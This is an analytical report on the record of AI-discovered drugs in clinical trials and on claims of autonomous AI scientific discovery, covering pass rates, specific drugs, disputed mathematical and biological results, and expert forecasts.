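Companies have been testing AI-discovered drugs in people for about ten years, so there is now a small record to judge them by. By November 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any of them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The agency is due to decide on zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, in March 2027, but people disagree about whether it counts as AI-discovered.

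### What makes a drug AI-discovered

A developer can use AI to choose the target, design the molecule, or rank compounds and predict how they will behave in the body. Some companies call a drug AI-discovered if AI helped with one of these steps, others only if it helped with all of them. Charlotte Deane of the University of Oxford says in Human Progress' *How AI uncovers new ways to tackle difficult diseases* that nobody has defined the term, and that people did a lot of the work in every example so far. FDA approval records can't settle which drugs count, because they don't show whether a developer used AI, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026).

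The biotechnology company Nimbus and the software company Schrödinger discovered zasocitinib together, as Schrödinger describes in Extrapolations' *Selective TYK2 Inhibition*. In 2011 they chose to target TYK2, an enzyme involved in inflammation, because genetic studies had linked it to immune diseases. Schrödinger's software then calculated how tightly each possible drug would bind to the enzyme, using the physics of the atoms involved rather than looking for patterns in earlier examples, as machine learning does.

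The team already had a candidate when a rival, Bristol Myers Squibb, published evidence that a drug could switch TYK2 off by binding to a different part of it. Nimbus's candidate bound to a part that is nearly identical in three related enzymes, which makes side effects more likely. The team started again and found promising structures for the new site in about three months. It then assessed more than 13,000 compounds by computer, work that Schrödinger says would have taken over five years in the laboratory.

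Reuters' *Takeda's AI-crafted psoriasis pill succeeds in late-stage studies* (2025) and BioSpace's *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* both credit AI in their headlines. AIAIAI.FYI reports that Peter Tummino, who runs research at Nimbus, would not call the pill the "first AI-approved drug" because Nimbus found the compound in 2020. The AI label has some basis, since Nimbus combined some machine learning with the physics, but the target came from genetics and the crucial change of plan came from a competitor's paper.

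The first AI-discovered drug could win approval in 2027 if zasocitinib counts as AI-discovered. Otherwise, the next candidates will not have Phase 3 results until late 2028 at the earliest. Either way, zasocitinib took a long time to develop. Nimbus needed about nine years to get from the target to the compound, and the trials and FDA review will have taken almost seven more.

### Pass rates

Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) made the first count, in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*. They looked at more than 100 companies built around AI and found 75 drugs and vaccines that had entered trials since 2015. Their definition was broad, including old drugs for which AI had found a new use and drugs aimed at a target AI had found. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* gives the numbers behind their percentages. The ranges in the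 table are 95% confidence intervals calculated from those numbers.

| Phase | Drugs with a result | Passed | Pass rate | Plausible range for the true rate | Usual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 24 | 21 | 88% | 68–97% | 40–65% |
| Phase 2 | 10 | 4 | 40% | 12–74% | 28–40% |

Luck alone probably doesn't explain the Phase 1 result. If each drug had a 65% chance of passing, which is the top of the usual range, a group of 24 would do this well only about once in 75 tries. The Phase 2 result is consistent with a wide range of success rates. Even if each drug had only a 28% chance, four or more out of ten would pass about 30% of the time.

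*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* attributes the difference to what each phase tests. Phase 1 mostly tests whether a molecule is safe and how the body handles it, while Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients. If so, AI is good at designing molecules that are safe and that the body handles well, but not yet at identifying which targets matter. This fits Scannell's view that the industry's main problem is predicting what will work in people, though ten drugs are far too few to confirm it.

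Bender and colleagues have a less flattering explanation for the Phase 1 results, which *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* summarises. Most AI programmes work on well-known biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less common. Jayatunga and colleagues had considered this and noted that at least three of the drugs they studied had new targets and all three passed. But three ordinary drugs would all pass between 6% and 27% of the time, so this is weak evidence. If Bender and colleagues are right, the 40% pass rate in Phase 2 is slightly disappointing, because well-known targets should help there too. However, about half of the studies were in cancer, where drugs fail more often than average.

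The data have other weaknesses. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* warns that much of the information came from the companies themselves, which have every reason to publicise successes and may mention failures only in passing. Phase 1 failures were often business decisions, according to *Clinical potential of AI in drug discovery and development*, so some of the molecules may have been sound. But the industry averages also include drugs dropped for business reasons.

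Business decisions could also have inflated the Phase 1 pass rate. A large company with dozens of drugs can easily drop a mediocre one early, while a small AI company with only one or two has good reason to keep testing. If AI really raised the Phase 1 pass rate from 47% to 88% and later pass rates stayed the same, a new candidate's chance of approval would rise from under 7% to about 12%. But if the additional drugs that pass Phase 1 are ones a large company would have dropped, most will fail in Phase 2 and the chance of approval will hardly change.

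Newer reports add little to the count by Jayatunga and colleagues. In *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, Bilodeau (2026) writes that AI drugs do better in Phase 1, linking to a 2025 paper in *Nature Biotechnology*, but might lose their advantage later, linking to a paper in *Nature Medicine*. The second paper reports a trial of a single drug, rentosertib, so it is not another count of pass rates. The count by Jayatunga and colleagues ends in 2023, so its drugs with Phase 2 results probably date from before AlphaFold's predictions were public, and certainly from before today's AI agents.

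Some companies are now using AI on the later phases. Mahajan says drug developers very rarely lack interesting ideas, but testing each one is enormously expensive. His company, Noetik, tries to predict which cancer patients will respond to a drug, so that trials can enrol them. He puts the current failure rate of cancer drugs at 95% and would consider a 70% failure rate a success. That reduction would produce six times as many approvals from the same number of drugs, while even a perfect Phase 1 pass rate would only about double them. He admits it is not obvious that any of this work "has borne fruit yet".

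### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is a better test of AI than zasocitinib, because AI both chose its target and designed its molecule. Insilico Medicine developed it to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis, even with existing drugs, according to PharmaVoice. Insilico's software analysed molecular data from patients' tissue and picked out the enzyme TNIK. One of the trial's lead investigators says nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before. Other software then generated molecules that might block the enzyme and improved them step by step.

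*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* puts the time from finding the target to refining the molecule at about 18 months, compared with the usual four to five years. Insilico Medicine says in *AI Meets IPF* that it now takes an average of 13 months to go from starting a project to having a drug candidate. It adds that "none of these advances matter" if the drugs don't succeed in trials.

Phase 1 testing of rentosertib began in 2021 and raised no serious safety concerns. In the Phase 2a trial, 71 patients at 21 Chinese hospitals took rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, but researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 mL in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 mL in patients on the placebo. The increase is unusual because existing drugs only slow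 the loss of lung capacity.

However, the trial tested three dosing schedules and a placebo, so fewer than 20 patients took the highest dose. IntuitionLabs gives the 95% confidence interval for their improvement as 10.9 to 185.9 mL. If results in the placebo group varied about as much, the interval for the difference between the two groups would be roughly −5 to 242 mL. The drug may therefore work very well or not at all, and researchers need a larger trial to find out.

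Promising early results in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis have been misleading before. Pamrevlumab, a drug discovered without AI, slowed the loss of lung capacity in a Phase 2 trial of about 100 patients, but in 2023 it did no better than a placebo in Phase 3.

Rentosertib's Phase 3 trial treated its first patient in September 2026. It will compare the drug with a placebo for a year in about 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres, and the main results are due in October 2029, according to the trial registry. A lead investigator hopes for approval three to four years after the start of Phase 3. The main results are not due until just after the three-year mark, so the table below assumes approval after four years. It also assumes that the 18-month search ended at the beginning of 2021.

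| Stage | Dates | Months | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From target to candidate | Mid-2019 to early 2021 | 18 | 13% |
| Animal tests, Phase 1, Phase 2a and the waits between them | Early 2021 to September 2026 | 68 | 51% |
| Phase 3, up to the main results | September 2026 to October 2029 | 37 | 28% |
| Remaining analysis and review | October 2029 to September 2030 | 11 | 8% |

If everything goes well, rentosertib will have taken about 134 months, or a little over 11 years. With a conventional search of four to five years, it would have taken 164 to 176 months. AI made the search about three times as fast, but the whole programme only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. An instant search would have saved only another 18 months.

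The stage between the search and Phase 3 is the longest. Patients in the Phase 2a trial took the drug for 12 weeks, so waiting for it to act can't account for most of those 68 months. Safety tests in animals had to come first, but much of the time probably went to preparing trials, finding patients, analysing results and raising money. An AI that sped up this work would have helped more than a faster search.

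### Zasocitinib and GB-0895

Zasocitinib, whose label as an AI-discovered drug is disputed, has done well in trials. The Japanese drug company Takeda agreed in December 2022 to buy it for $4 billion up front and up to $2 billion more. In two Phase 3 trials, 69 to 71% of psoriasis patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13% on a placebo. Another trial compared it with Sotyktu, a Bristol Myers Squibb pill that acts on the same enzyme. After 16 weeks, 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 14% on Sotyktu, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

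These are excellent results, and the FDA will probably approve the drug. Better design can evidently produce a better medicine as well as a faster one to develop. But doctors already knew that blocking TYK2 helps people with psoriasis, and the FDA had approved Sotyktu in 2022. Zasocitinib was therefore unlikely to fail for the reason most drugs fail in Phase 2.

Nimbus deliberately avoids that risk. Tummino told Hollan (2025), in *Computational Chemistry in Drug Discovery*, that the company chooses well-validated targets and tries to make better molecules for them than its competitors. He thinks the industry cares too much about speed, because companies in a hurry choose targets that are easy to drug over those that matter most to the disease, and then risk failing in Phase 2. If he is right, pursuing speed, the measure AI companies most like to advertise, could lead them to worse drugs.

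GB-0895 is an antibody for severe asthma from Generate Biomedicines. It acts on a known target, a protein called TSLP that sets off inflammation in the airways. Doctors already treat severe asthma with another TSLP antibody, given every four weeks. Generate says it used AI to make GB-0895 bind more tightly and last longer, so that patients would need an injection only every six months.

Two Phase 3 trials of GB-0895 will enrol 786 people each. The first patient received the drug in January 2026, and Generate expects to finish enrolling in the first half of 2028, so recruitment alone will take more than two years. The main results should arrive between late 2028 and early 2029, according to estimates in the trial registry. GB-0895 could therefore reach the market before rentosertib. It would be more convenient for patients but not a new way to treat asthma.

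### Drugs that failed

Several of the first drugs from AI companies that had promised a new age of drug discovery failed or lost their developers' support in 2022 and 2023, according to Endpoints News' *After years of hype, the first AI-designed drugs fall short*. The British company Exscientia designed two of them. Its partner Sumitomo stopped developing DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, after Phase 1. The drug had appeared safe, and *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* notes that such decisions often have as much to do with competition and strategy as with the molecule. Exscientia stopped developing the cancer drug EXS-21546 after a competitor's data suggested that drugs of this kind don't work well, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*.

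Recursion, which uses AI to find new uses for existing compounds, bought Exscientia in 2024. According to Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025), Recursion shelved three drugs in May 2025 to cut costs. One was REC-994, a treatment for a disease in which abnormal blood vessels form in the brain. Brain scans had suggested some benefit after a year, but longer follow-up did not confirm it.

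| Drug | Developer | Condition | AI's part | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSP-1181 | Exscientia and Sumitomo | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Designed the molecule | Stopped after Phase 1 |
| EXS-21546 | Exscientia | Cancer | Designed the molecule | Stopped during Phase 1/2 |
| BEN-2293 | BenevolentAI | Eczema | Helped choose the target | Safe but ineffective in Phase 2a |
| REC-994 | Recursion | Abnormal blood vessels in the brain | Found a new use for an old compound | Early signs of benefit did not last |
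| VRG50635 | Verge Genomics | ALS, a fatal nerve disease | Helped choose the target | Stopped after an early trial |

The failures of BEN-2293 and VRG50635 count most against the forecasts, because AI had helped choose both drugs' targets. If AI were already good at working out what causes a disease, such drugs should do better than average. But eczema and ALS are only two diseases, and nearly every drug tried against ALS has failed.

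AI-designed molecules can also be harmful. In 2025 Schrödinger stopped developing its leukaemia drug, SGR-2921, after two treatment-related deaths in Phase 1.

More than nine in ten drugs discovered without AI that enter trials fail, so a handful of failures is no evidence that AI makes drugs worse. Even if AI doubled the chance of approval, about 87% of drugs would still fail. The failures do count against more extravagant claims, such as the claim that software can turn drug design into ordinary engineering.

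Recursion still has several drugs in trials. It licensed one, REC-4881, from Takeda after AI suggested it as a treatment for familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited condition in which people develop hundreds or thousands of growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. No drug exists for the condition. Over three months, REC-4881 reduced the amount of growths by a median of 43%, PharmaVoice reports, and most patients still had fewer growths 12 weeks after they stopped taking it. The trial is due to finish in 2027 and will have to show whether having fewer growths leads to less cancer or surgery.

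Lack of money may end other programmes before anyone learns whether the drugs work. Investors made more than 40 venture capital deals with AI drug companies in 2021, worth about $1.8 billion. In the first months of 2025, up to September, they made fewer than 20, worth about half as much, according to figures that Fortune cites. Isomorphic Labs is an exception, with $5 billion in new funding.

### Isomorphic's missed date

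Hassabis founded Isomorphic in 2021 to turn AlphaFold's success into medicines. In January 2025 he said he hoped to have AI-designed drugs in trials by the end of the year. That July, Fortune (2025) described the company's plan to design its own drugs for cancer and immune diseases, test them in early trials and then license them. But Isomorphic still had no drug in trials in January 2026, according to *Inside Big Pharma and VC's big bet on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *AI can now design drugs in seconds* (Dubach) gives the new target as late 2026. The company does not seem to have announced a first patient by the end of November.

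A year's delay is common in drug development and could have many causes. But it is relevant to Hassabis's suggestion that AI might cut drug design to months or even weeks, because Isomorphic has had five years, ample money and some of the best software in the field. Its president, Max Jaderberg, told Fortune that "real scientific processes and real wet-lab work" are humbling. Fiona Marshall, who runs biomedical research at Novartis, an Isomorphic partner, thinks AI could eventually take five years off the average discovery time but can't replace safety trials in people.

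If Isomorphic treats its first patient in December 2026 and the drug takes the usual seven to ten years to pass trials and win approval, the drug will reach the market between late 2033 and late 2036. Hassabis's "next decade or so" for ending all disease, counted from April 2025, ends at about the same time.

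## Forecasts of AI scientists, and what such systems have found

The AI behind most of the drugs now in trials did one job, such as choosing a target or designing a molecule. Amodei's forecast depends on AI that can do all of a biologist's work. Researchers call such a system an AI scientist, which carries out most of a research project, from forming a hypothesis to interpreting the results, with little human direction. King (2026) points out in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that a program that only makes predictions doesn't qualify, because people still decide what to ask it and what its answers mean.

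### When AI scientists are due

The most distant date comes from Hiroaki Kitano, a Japanese systems biologist. His Nobel Turing Challenge, set out in 2021, is to build AI by 2050 that can make Nobel-quality discoveries with a high degree of autonomy. The date is a goal rather than a prediction. Ross King, who led the team that built two early robot scientists and so isn't a neutral judge, believes progress is ahead of schedule. Waiting for a Nobel Prize would be a slow way to judge whether the challenge had been met. In 1982 Dan Shechtman first saw a quasicrystal, a material whose atoms form an ordered pattern that never repeats, and he won the prize 29 years later.

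OpenAI has set much earlier dates. In October 2025 Altman announced that the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, but added that it might "totally fail" (Cawley, 2026, *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*). In September 2026 OpenAI said it had met the first goal (Fortune, 2026). It defined the intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", whereas the researcher due in 2028 would set its own questions.

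OpenAI judged its success by its own metrics. It also reported that agents put in 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour in its research organisation, but this measures how much the agents worked, not how much they achieved. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes a more informative update from November, in which agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involved in running models. OpenAI says people are still central to the work. Its goals also seem to be mainly about AI research, where most experiments run on computers, so an automated researcher in 2028 might still be unable to run a biology project.

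Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil expected slower progress. He gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself so fast that it surpassed every human expert before 2029, and his median estimate for full automation was 2040.

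These dates matter for medicine because Amodei's deadline depends on when powerful AI arrives. The compressed century would end between 2035 and 2040 if powerful AI arrives in 2030, and between 2045 and 2050 if it arrives in 2040. Full automation is a more demanding standard than powerful AI, though, so Erdil might expect powerful AI somewhat sooner.

### What would count as an autonomous discovery

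Companies describe very different results as discoveries by AI. To compare them, a reader needs to know four things:

1. Whether the result was new, both to other researchers and to the system, which may have met it in its training data or in a user's prompt.
2. How much the machine contributed, which means asking what people would have found without it.
3. What people contributed, including the choice of problem, hints along the way and the selection of results to publish. Only a detailed record can show this.
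4. Whether someone with no stake in the system has confirmed the result.

King describes Adam, a robot his team built, as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge by itself. In work published in 2009, Adam looked for the yeast genes that encode certain enzymes. It chose experiments that would distinguish between rival hypotheses, carried them out with laboratory robots and updated the probability of each hypothesis. People had chosen the field and supplied the background knowledge in a form the robot could use. Adam's discoveries were genuine but modest, and the people who confirmed them by hand belonged to the team that had built it.

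Author lists don't show how much people contributed. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a running series on mathematics and AI, reports that OpenAI now publishes its mathematical results under the company's name alone, Anthropic lists its model Claude as an author, and Google DeepMind still names its researchers. An OpenAI spokesperson said one paper had no names on it because everyone at the company had worked on it. Hexagon, a new archive for mathematics papers, collects more useful information by requiring contributors to disclose how much of the text an AI wrote and how much of it they understand.

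### Two famous problems

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems that each carried a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow could develop infinite speeds. OpenAI's proof shows that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026).

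The 88-hour figure does not include earlier work by people. According to the software developer Simon Willison, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had spent almost a year on related problems, with the help of AI from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, explains that they were following a programme Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about this unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen it. Even if the agents wrote the whole proof themselves, their approach may have come from people, so a complete log of those 88 hours would not settle how much credit the agents deserve.

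On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger result, in which the fluid reaches infinite speeds without any outside force. The same day Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture from 1859 is about where a certain function equals zero. The locations of those zeros determine how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, calls it the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

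*Re* (Borretti, 2026) quotes at length from a short note in which Alpöge described how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge had been preparing for the problem since he was a student. He guided Claude towards combining two quite different ideas that appeared in a simpler setting, and then pointed it to a similar situation in the real problem. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

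Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, concludes that current AI could not have done this alone, but Alpöge's account shows only that it didn't. Slightly better evidence is that Claude failed when Anthropic asked it to tackle the hypothesis earlier, though it did find a different new result about the Riemann zeta function. Claude may have improved since then, so the failure doesn't prove that Alpöge's guidance was essential. The mathematician who blogs as Persiflage (2026), in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, doesn't know how much of Alpöge's success reflects his skill with AI and how much his access to better models and more computing power, but guesses "surely some of both". Other mathematicians could test this by trying comparable problems with the same model and budget.

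An earlier result had less visible human input. In October, OpenAI published a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the weaker statement that the zeros stay a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. Human experts have since worked through the argument, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The proof of the full hypothesis is harder to follow because it consists of 17 million lines of computer code. One expert told Quanta that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization".

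### Why mathematics moved first

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) appeared one day after Alpöge's announcement and certified that the proof was correct. Volunteers first confirmed that the theorem he had proved was the Riemann hypothesis by comparing it with a statement that experts had already vetted. Dozens of people then built the code on their own machines and got the same output. They also ran the proof through several independent checkers written in different programming languages. Two of these checkers have been mathematically proved never to accept a false proof.

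None of this required trusting Anthropic or Claude, or even understanding the argument. Biology has no such test, because a hypothesis about a protein can be false even if it is stated precisely and follows logically from everything in the literature.

AI has also sped up the writing of proofs in Lean. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours, or about 66 working years, to translate OpenAI's 166-page paper into Lean. OpenAI did it in 17 hours. The estimate rests on a guess that a page of research takes 20 times as much effort as a page of an undergraduate textbook. The comparison is also between hours of labour and elapsed time, and if a thousand agents shared the job, they worked 17,000 hours in total. Even so, a task that would have occupied a large team for years now takes less than a day.

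Quick checking also lets an AI make thousands of attempts, learn from the errors and keep the one that works. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, note that a proof checker either accepts a result or reports the error within seconds. For a new battery material, by contrast, one computer calculation takes hours and only suggests whether the material would be stable, and making it can take months. Other researchers had independently made 736 of DeepMind's 2.2 million predicted crystals, or about one in 3,000, by the time DeepMind published the predictions.

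The contrast with medicine is even greater. In the 88 hours that OpenAI's agents spent on Navier–Stokes, a human cell in a dish would have divided three or four times. For this reason, Tomašev and colleagues expect faster progress in fields where computers can check the results. They warn that if AI can produce hypotheses with almost no effort, the backlog will move to laboratory testing. An AI scientist in biology would therefore need to judge whether an idea is worth an experiment, a skill that mathematics hardly tests.

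Patel's inference from mathematics to every other field is uncertain for the same reason. Williams suggests that the ability to solve the hardest mathematical problems may not transfer far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming. Or it may transfer quite well to forming hypotheses but do little to speed up testing them. AI could then match the best biologists by 2030 without biology advancing ten times as fast.

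### A new enzyme system, or someone else's

Anthropic announced its most prominent biological discovery in September 2026. About 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. Their search took almost 20,000 agent-hours, which would be about ten years of one researcher's work if an agent does as much in an hour as a person, but nobody has shown that.

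Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of copying deliberately, but thought people had probably guided the search more than the company suggested. In The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude was not trained on users' conversations and that the company's biology team can't read them.

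If Anthropic is right, the two teams found the system separately. Anthropic would then share the credit, but the overlap would be good evidence that the system is real, because two independent searches found it. If information did pass from Copenhagen to Claude, the overlap would not be independent evidence, and the agents would have contributed less to the discovery. Outsiders can't tell which happened from the companies' and researchers' statements alone. They would need the agents' instructions and logs, and the dates and contents of the Copenhagen team's conversations.

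As of early October, nobody knew what the new system does. Biologists took twenty years to work out what CRISPR does after Ishino found it in 1987. They should need much less time now, because they have far better databases and tools and know that such systems often defend bacteria against viruses. But they will still have to put the enzymes into cells and see what happens before they can tell whether what the agents found is important.

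### Results from the laboratory

In 2025 FutureHouse used Robin, one of the systems that did weeks of research in hours, to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin reviewed the literature and proposed helping the cells that support the retina to clear away debris. It suggested drugs that might do this, and researchers tested them on cultured cells. Robin then analysed the results and proposed more drugs. One of these, ripasudil, which Japanese doctors already use to treat glaucoma, made the cells clear more debris. Robin also proposed a follow-up experiment, in which the treated cells had a more active gene for a pump that removes fats. This may help explain the effect.

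Robin did most of the reasoning and revised its suggestions after seeing data. But Bisht and colleagues point out that people specified the problem and decided what would count as success, and people also did the laboratory work. The experiment shows that ripasudil affects a process in cells that may matter in the disease, but not that the drug preserves sight.

José Penadés of Imperial College London tested Google's Co-Scientist, in which several agents propose, debate and rank hypotheses, by asking it how certain pieces of DNA that travel between bacteria had come to be in so many different species. These pieces can build the shell of a virus but not its tail. After two days, Co-Scientist's leading suggestion was that the pieces use tails from a variety of viruses, which lets them enter a variety of bacteria. Penadés's team had already shown this in the laboratory over several years but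 had not yet published it.

The result was unusually well confirmed for AI work in biology, because the experiments were complete before the system gave its answer. Its novelty is more doubtful. *New Scientist* reported that the team had published a 2023 paper on how these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses, and that Co-Scientist had been given the paper. The system still had to infer that the tails could come from viruses that infect other species. That step was useful, but much smaller than the comparison of two days with several years suggests. Penadés had also given the system a very well-chosen question.

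| Result | Was it new? | What people contributed | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, with outside force | Yes, but rivals were close | Earlier work on the approach; how much OpenAI's agents owed to it is in dispute | Computer-checked proof |
| Riemann hypothesis | Yes | Months of guidance from an expert | Several independent checkers, within a day |
| CRISPR-like enzyme system | In dispute | In dispute | Function unknown in early October |
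| Ripasudil for a form of blindness | A new use for an existing drug | The problem, the measure of success and the laboratory work | Tests in cells by the developers |
| Borrowed virus tails | In part | The question and a paper containing a strong clue | Laboratory work done beforehand |

Williams also mentions a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI. Masullo had shown it to other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement, but they are still checking it.

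### Whether today's agents are built for the job

Bisht and colleagues accept that AI is already a useful collaborator. They argue that bigger models and better software around them will not produce an autonomous scientist, because the obstacles lie in how developers train and use the models. They exempt mathematics, so the Riemann proof doesn't refute their argument, but it helps show which of their reasons are fundamental and which apply only where checking is slow.

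Bisht and colleagues' argument starts with the choice of problems. AI needs data and a number to optimise, which draws researchers towards questions that have both. They cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers by Hao and colleagues, in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others and received almost five times as many citations, while the range of topics studied shrank by 4.6%. The analysis concerns people who choose AI as a tool, and productive scientists may be quicker to adopt it. Claude's earlier attempt at the Riemann hypothesis is slight evidence against the argument. Claude produced a result nobody had asked for, offered to write it up and recommended that a human expert check it. But people had chosen the subject, and Anthropic's mathematicians still had to work out how the result related to earlier research.

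Bisht and colleagues also object that the literature models learn from omits most failed experiments and the small tricks that make a method work. In a 2016 study by Raccuglia and colleagues, a program trained partly on unpublished failures was better than experienced chemists at predicting how to make new crystals. Mathematicians rarely publish their failures either, but an AI can produce as many of its own as it needs and use a computer to find out why each one failed. A biology laboratory would have to spend time and money on experiments to do the same. The objection therefore still holds for biology, though robotic laboratories that record every failure should gradually weaken it.

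Developers adjust their models to give answers that people like, which may push all models towards the same conventional ideas. In their own experiment, Bisht and colleagues asked 12 models from four companies for new hypotheses extending each of 102 papers on materials and biology. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between hypotheses from different companies' models averaged 0.69 for the biology papers, compared with 0.76 between repeated answers from a single model. Ten hypotheses from one model amounted to about 2.6 distinct ideas, while one from each of ten models amounted to only 3.1.

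A laboratory that consults several models evidently gets less variety than it might think. But the experiment had no human comparison, and ten biologists who read the same paper might also suggest much the same next steps. The experiment also didn't compare the models before and after developers adjusted them, so it can't show that the adjustment caused the similarity.

AI can reach conclusions that most experts did not expect. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a claim about points in a plane that had stood since 1946. Easy checking probably helped here too. If only one attempt in 10,000 departs from the usual thinking, 10,000 agents will produce one on average, and in mathematics they can check every attempt. A laboratory that can pay to test only ten hypotheses would probably never test the unusual one.

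The most worrying evidence is about how agents respond to results. Ríos-García and colleagues, whom the paper cites, examined more than 25,000 runs by AI agents in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and changed their minds after a refutation in only 26%. The same study found that the underlying model explained 41.4% of the variation in success, and the software built around it 1.5%. Bisht and colleagues conclude that better software won't solve the problem. The result also suggests that better models might, and models have improved a great deal in 2026. It challenges King's view that the individual parts of science can already be automated and that the remaining problem is to integrate them.

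Bisht and colleagues go too far when they write that current agents have no way to use physical results to correct the computer models behind their predictions. GPT-5 used results from Ginkgo's robots to design its next experiments, and Adam was revising its hypotheses in 2009. But both worked within narrow limits, and neither had to decide after a surprising result that the original question was wrong.

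The paper proposes requiring AI scientists to enter each hypothesis in a public register before testing it, a step that software can automate. This would make future claims easier to judge, because readers could see how many hypotheses had failed for each one a company announced. Other models could also learn from the failures. A register would have shown what Anthropic's 950 agents were looking for when they started, though not whether Claude had first got the idea from Copenhagen.

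## What surveys and forecasting questions show

Forecasts are easier to judge if someone writes them down with a date and a clear test. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict events, has collected such forecasts since June 2025 through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Some of the panel's questions are about science and medicine, and one of these is already largely settled.

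### The panel and its science questions

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts took part in the panel's first three surveys: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The institute did not recruit biologists, doctors or drug developers as a group. It also surveys roughly 1,400 members of the American public and 60 superforecasters, people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests.

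Panellists answer five or six questions roughly once a month. Experts can earn $2,000 a year, and the institute adds prizes for accuracy. For a quantity such as a share of sales, panellists give a best guess that they think is as likely to be too low as too high, and usually a range around it. The institute reports the median of these best guesses. It also weights the experts' answers to make the sample resemble the people it first set out to recruit, but this weighting barely changes the results.

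The survey on science ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025, with 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). The ranges in the table cover the middle half of each group's best guesses.

| Question | Date | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-discovered drugs' share of sales of recently approved US drugs | 2027 | 1.6% (0.5–4.1%) | Similar | Similar |
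| | 2030 | 5% (2.2–10%) | Similar | Similar |
| | 2040 | 25% (10–50%) | 45% (15–70%) | 15% (7–30%) |
| Share of physics papers that are "AI-engaged" (3% in 2022) | 2030 | 25% (15–50%) | Higher than the public | 20% |
| The same for materials science (2% in 2022) | 2030 | 30% (15–60%) | Higher than the public | 20% |
| The same for medicine (3% in 2022) | 2030 | 30% (20–50%) | Higher than the public | 24% |
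| Chance that AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem | End of 2027 | 10% (3–20%) | Similar | Similar |
| | End of 2030 | 20% (10–50%) | Similar | Similar |
| | End of 2040 | 60% (30–81%) | Similar | Similar |

The drug question covers drugs the FDA approved in a given year or the year before. A drug counts as AI-discovered if its discovery depended on post-2022 AI capabilities. The institute's staff will check what companies say about how they found each drug, and at least five outside specialists will settle doubtful cases.

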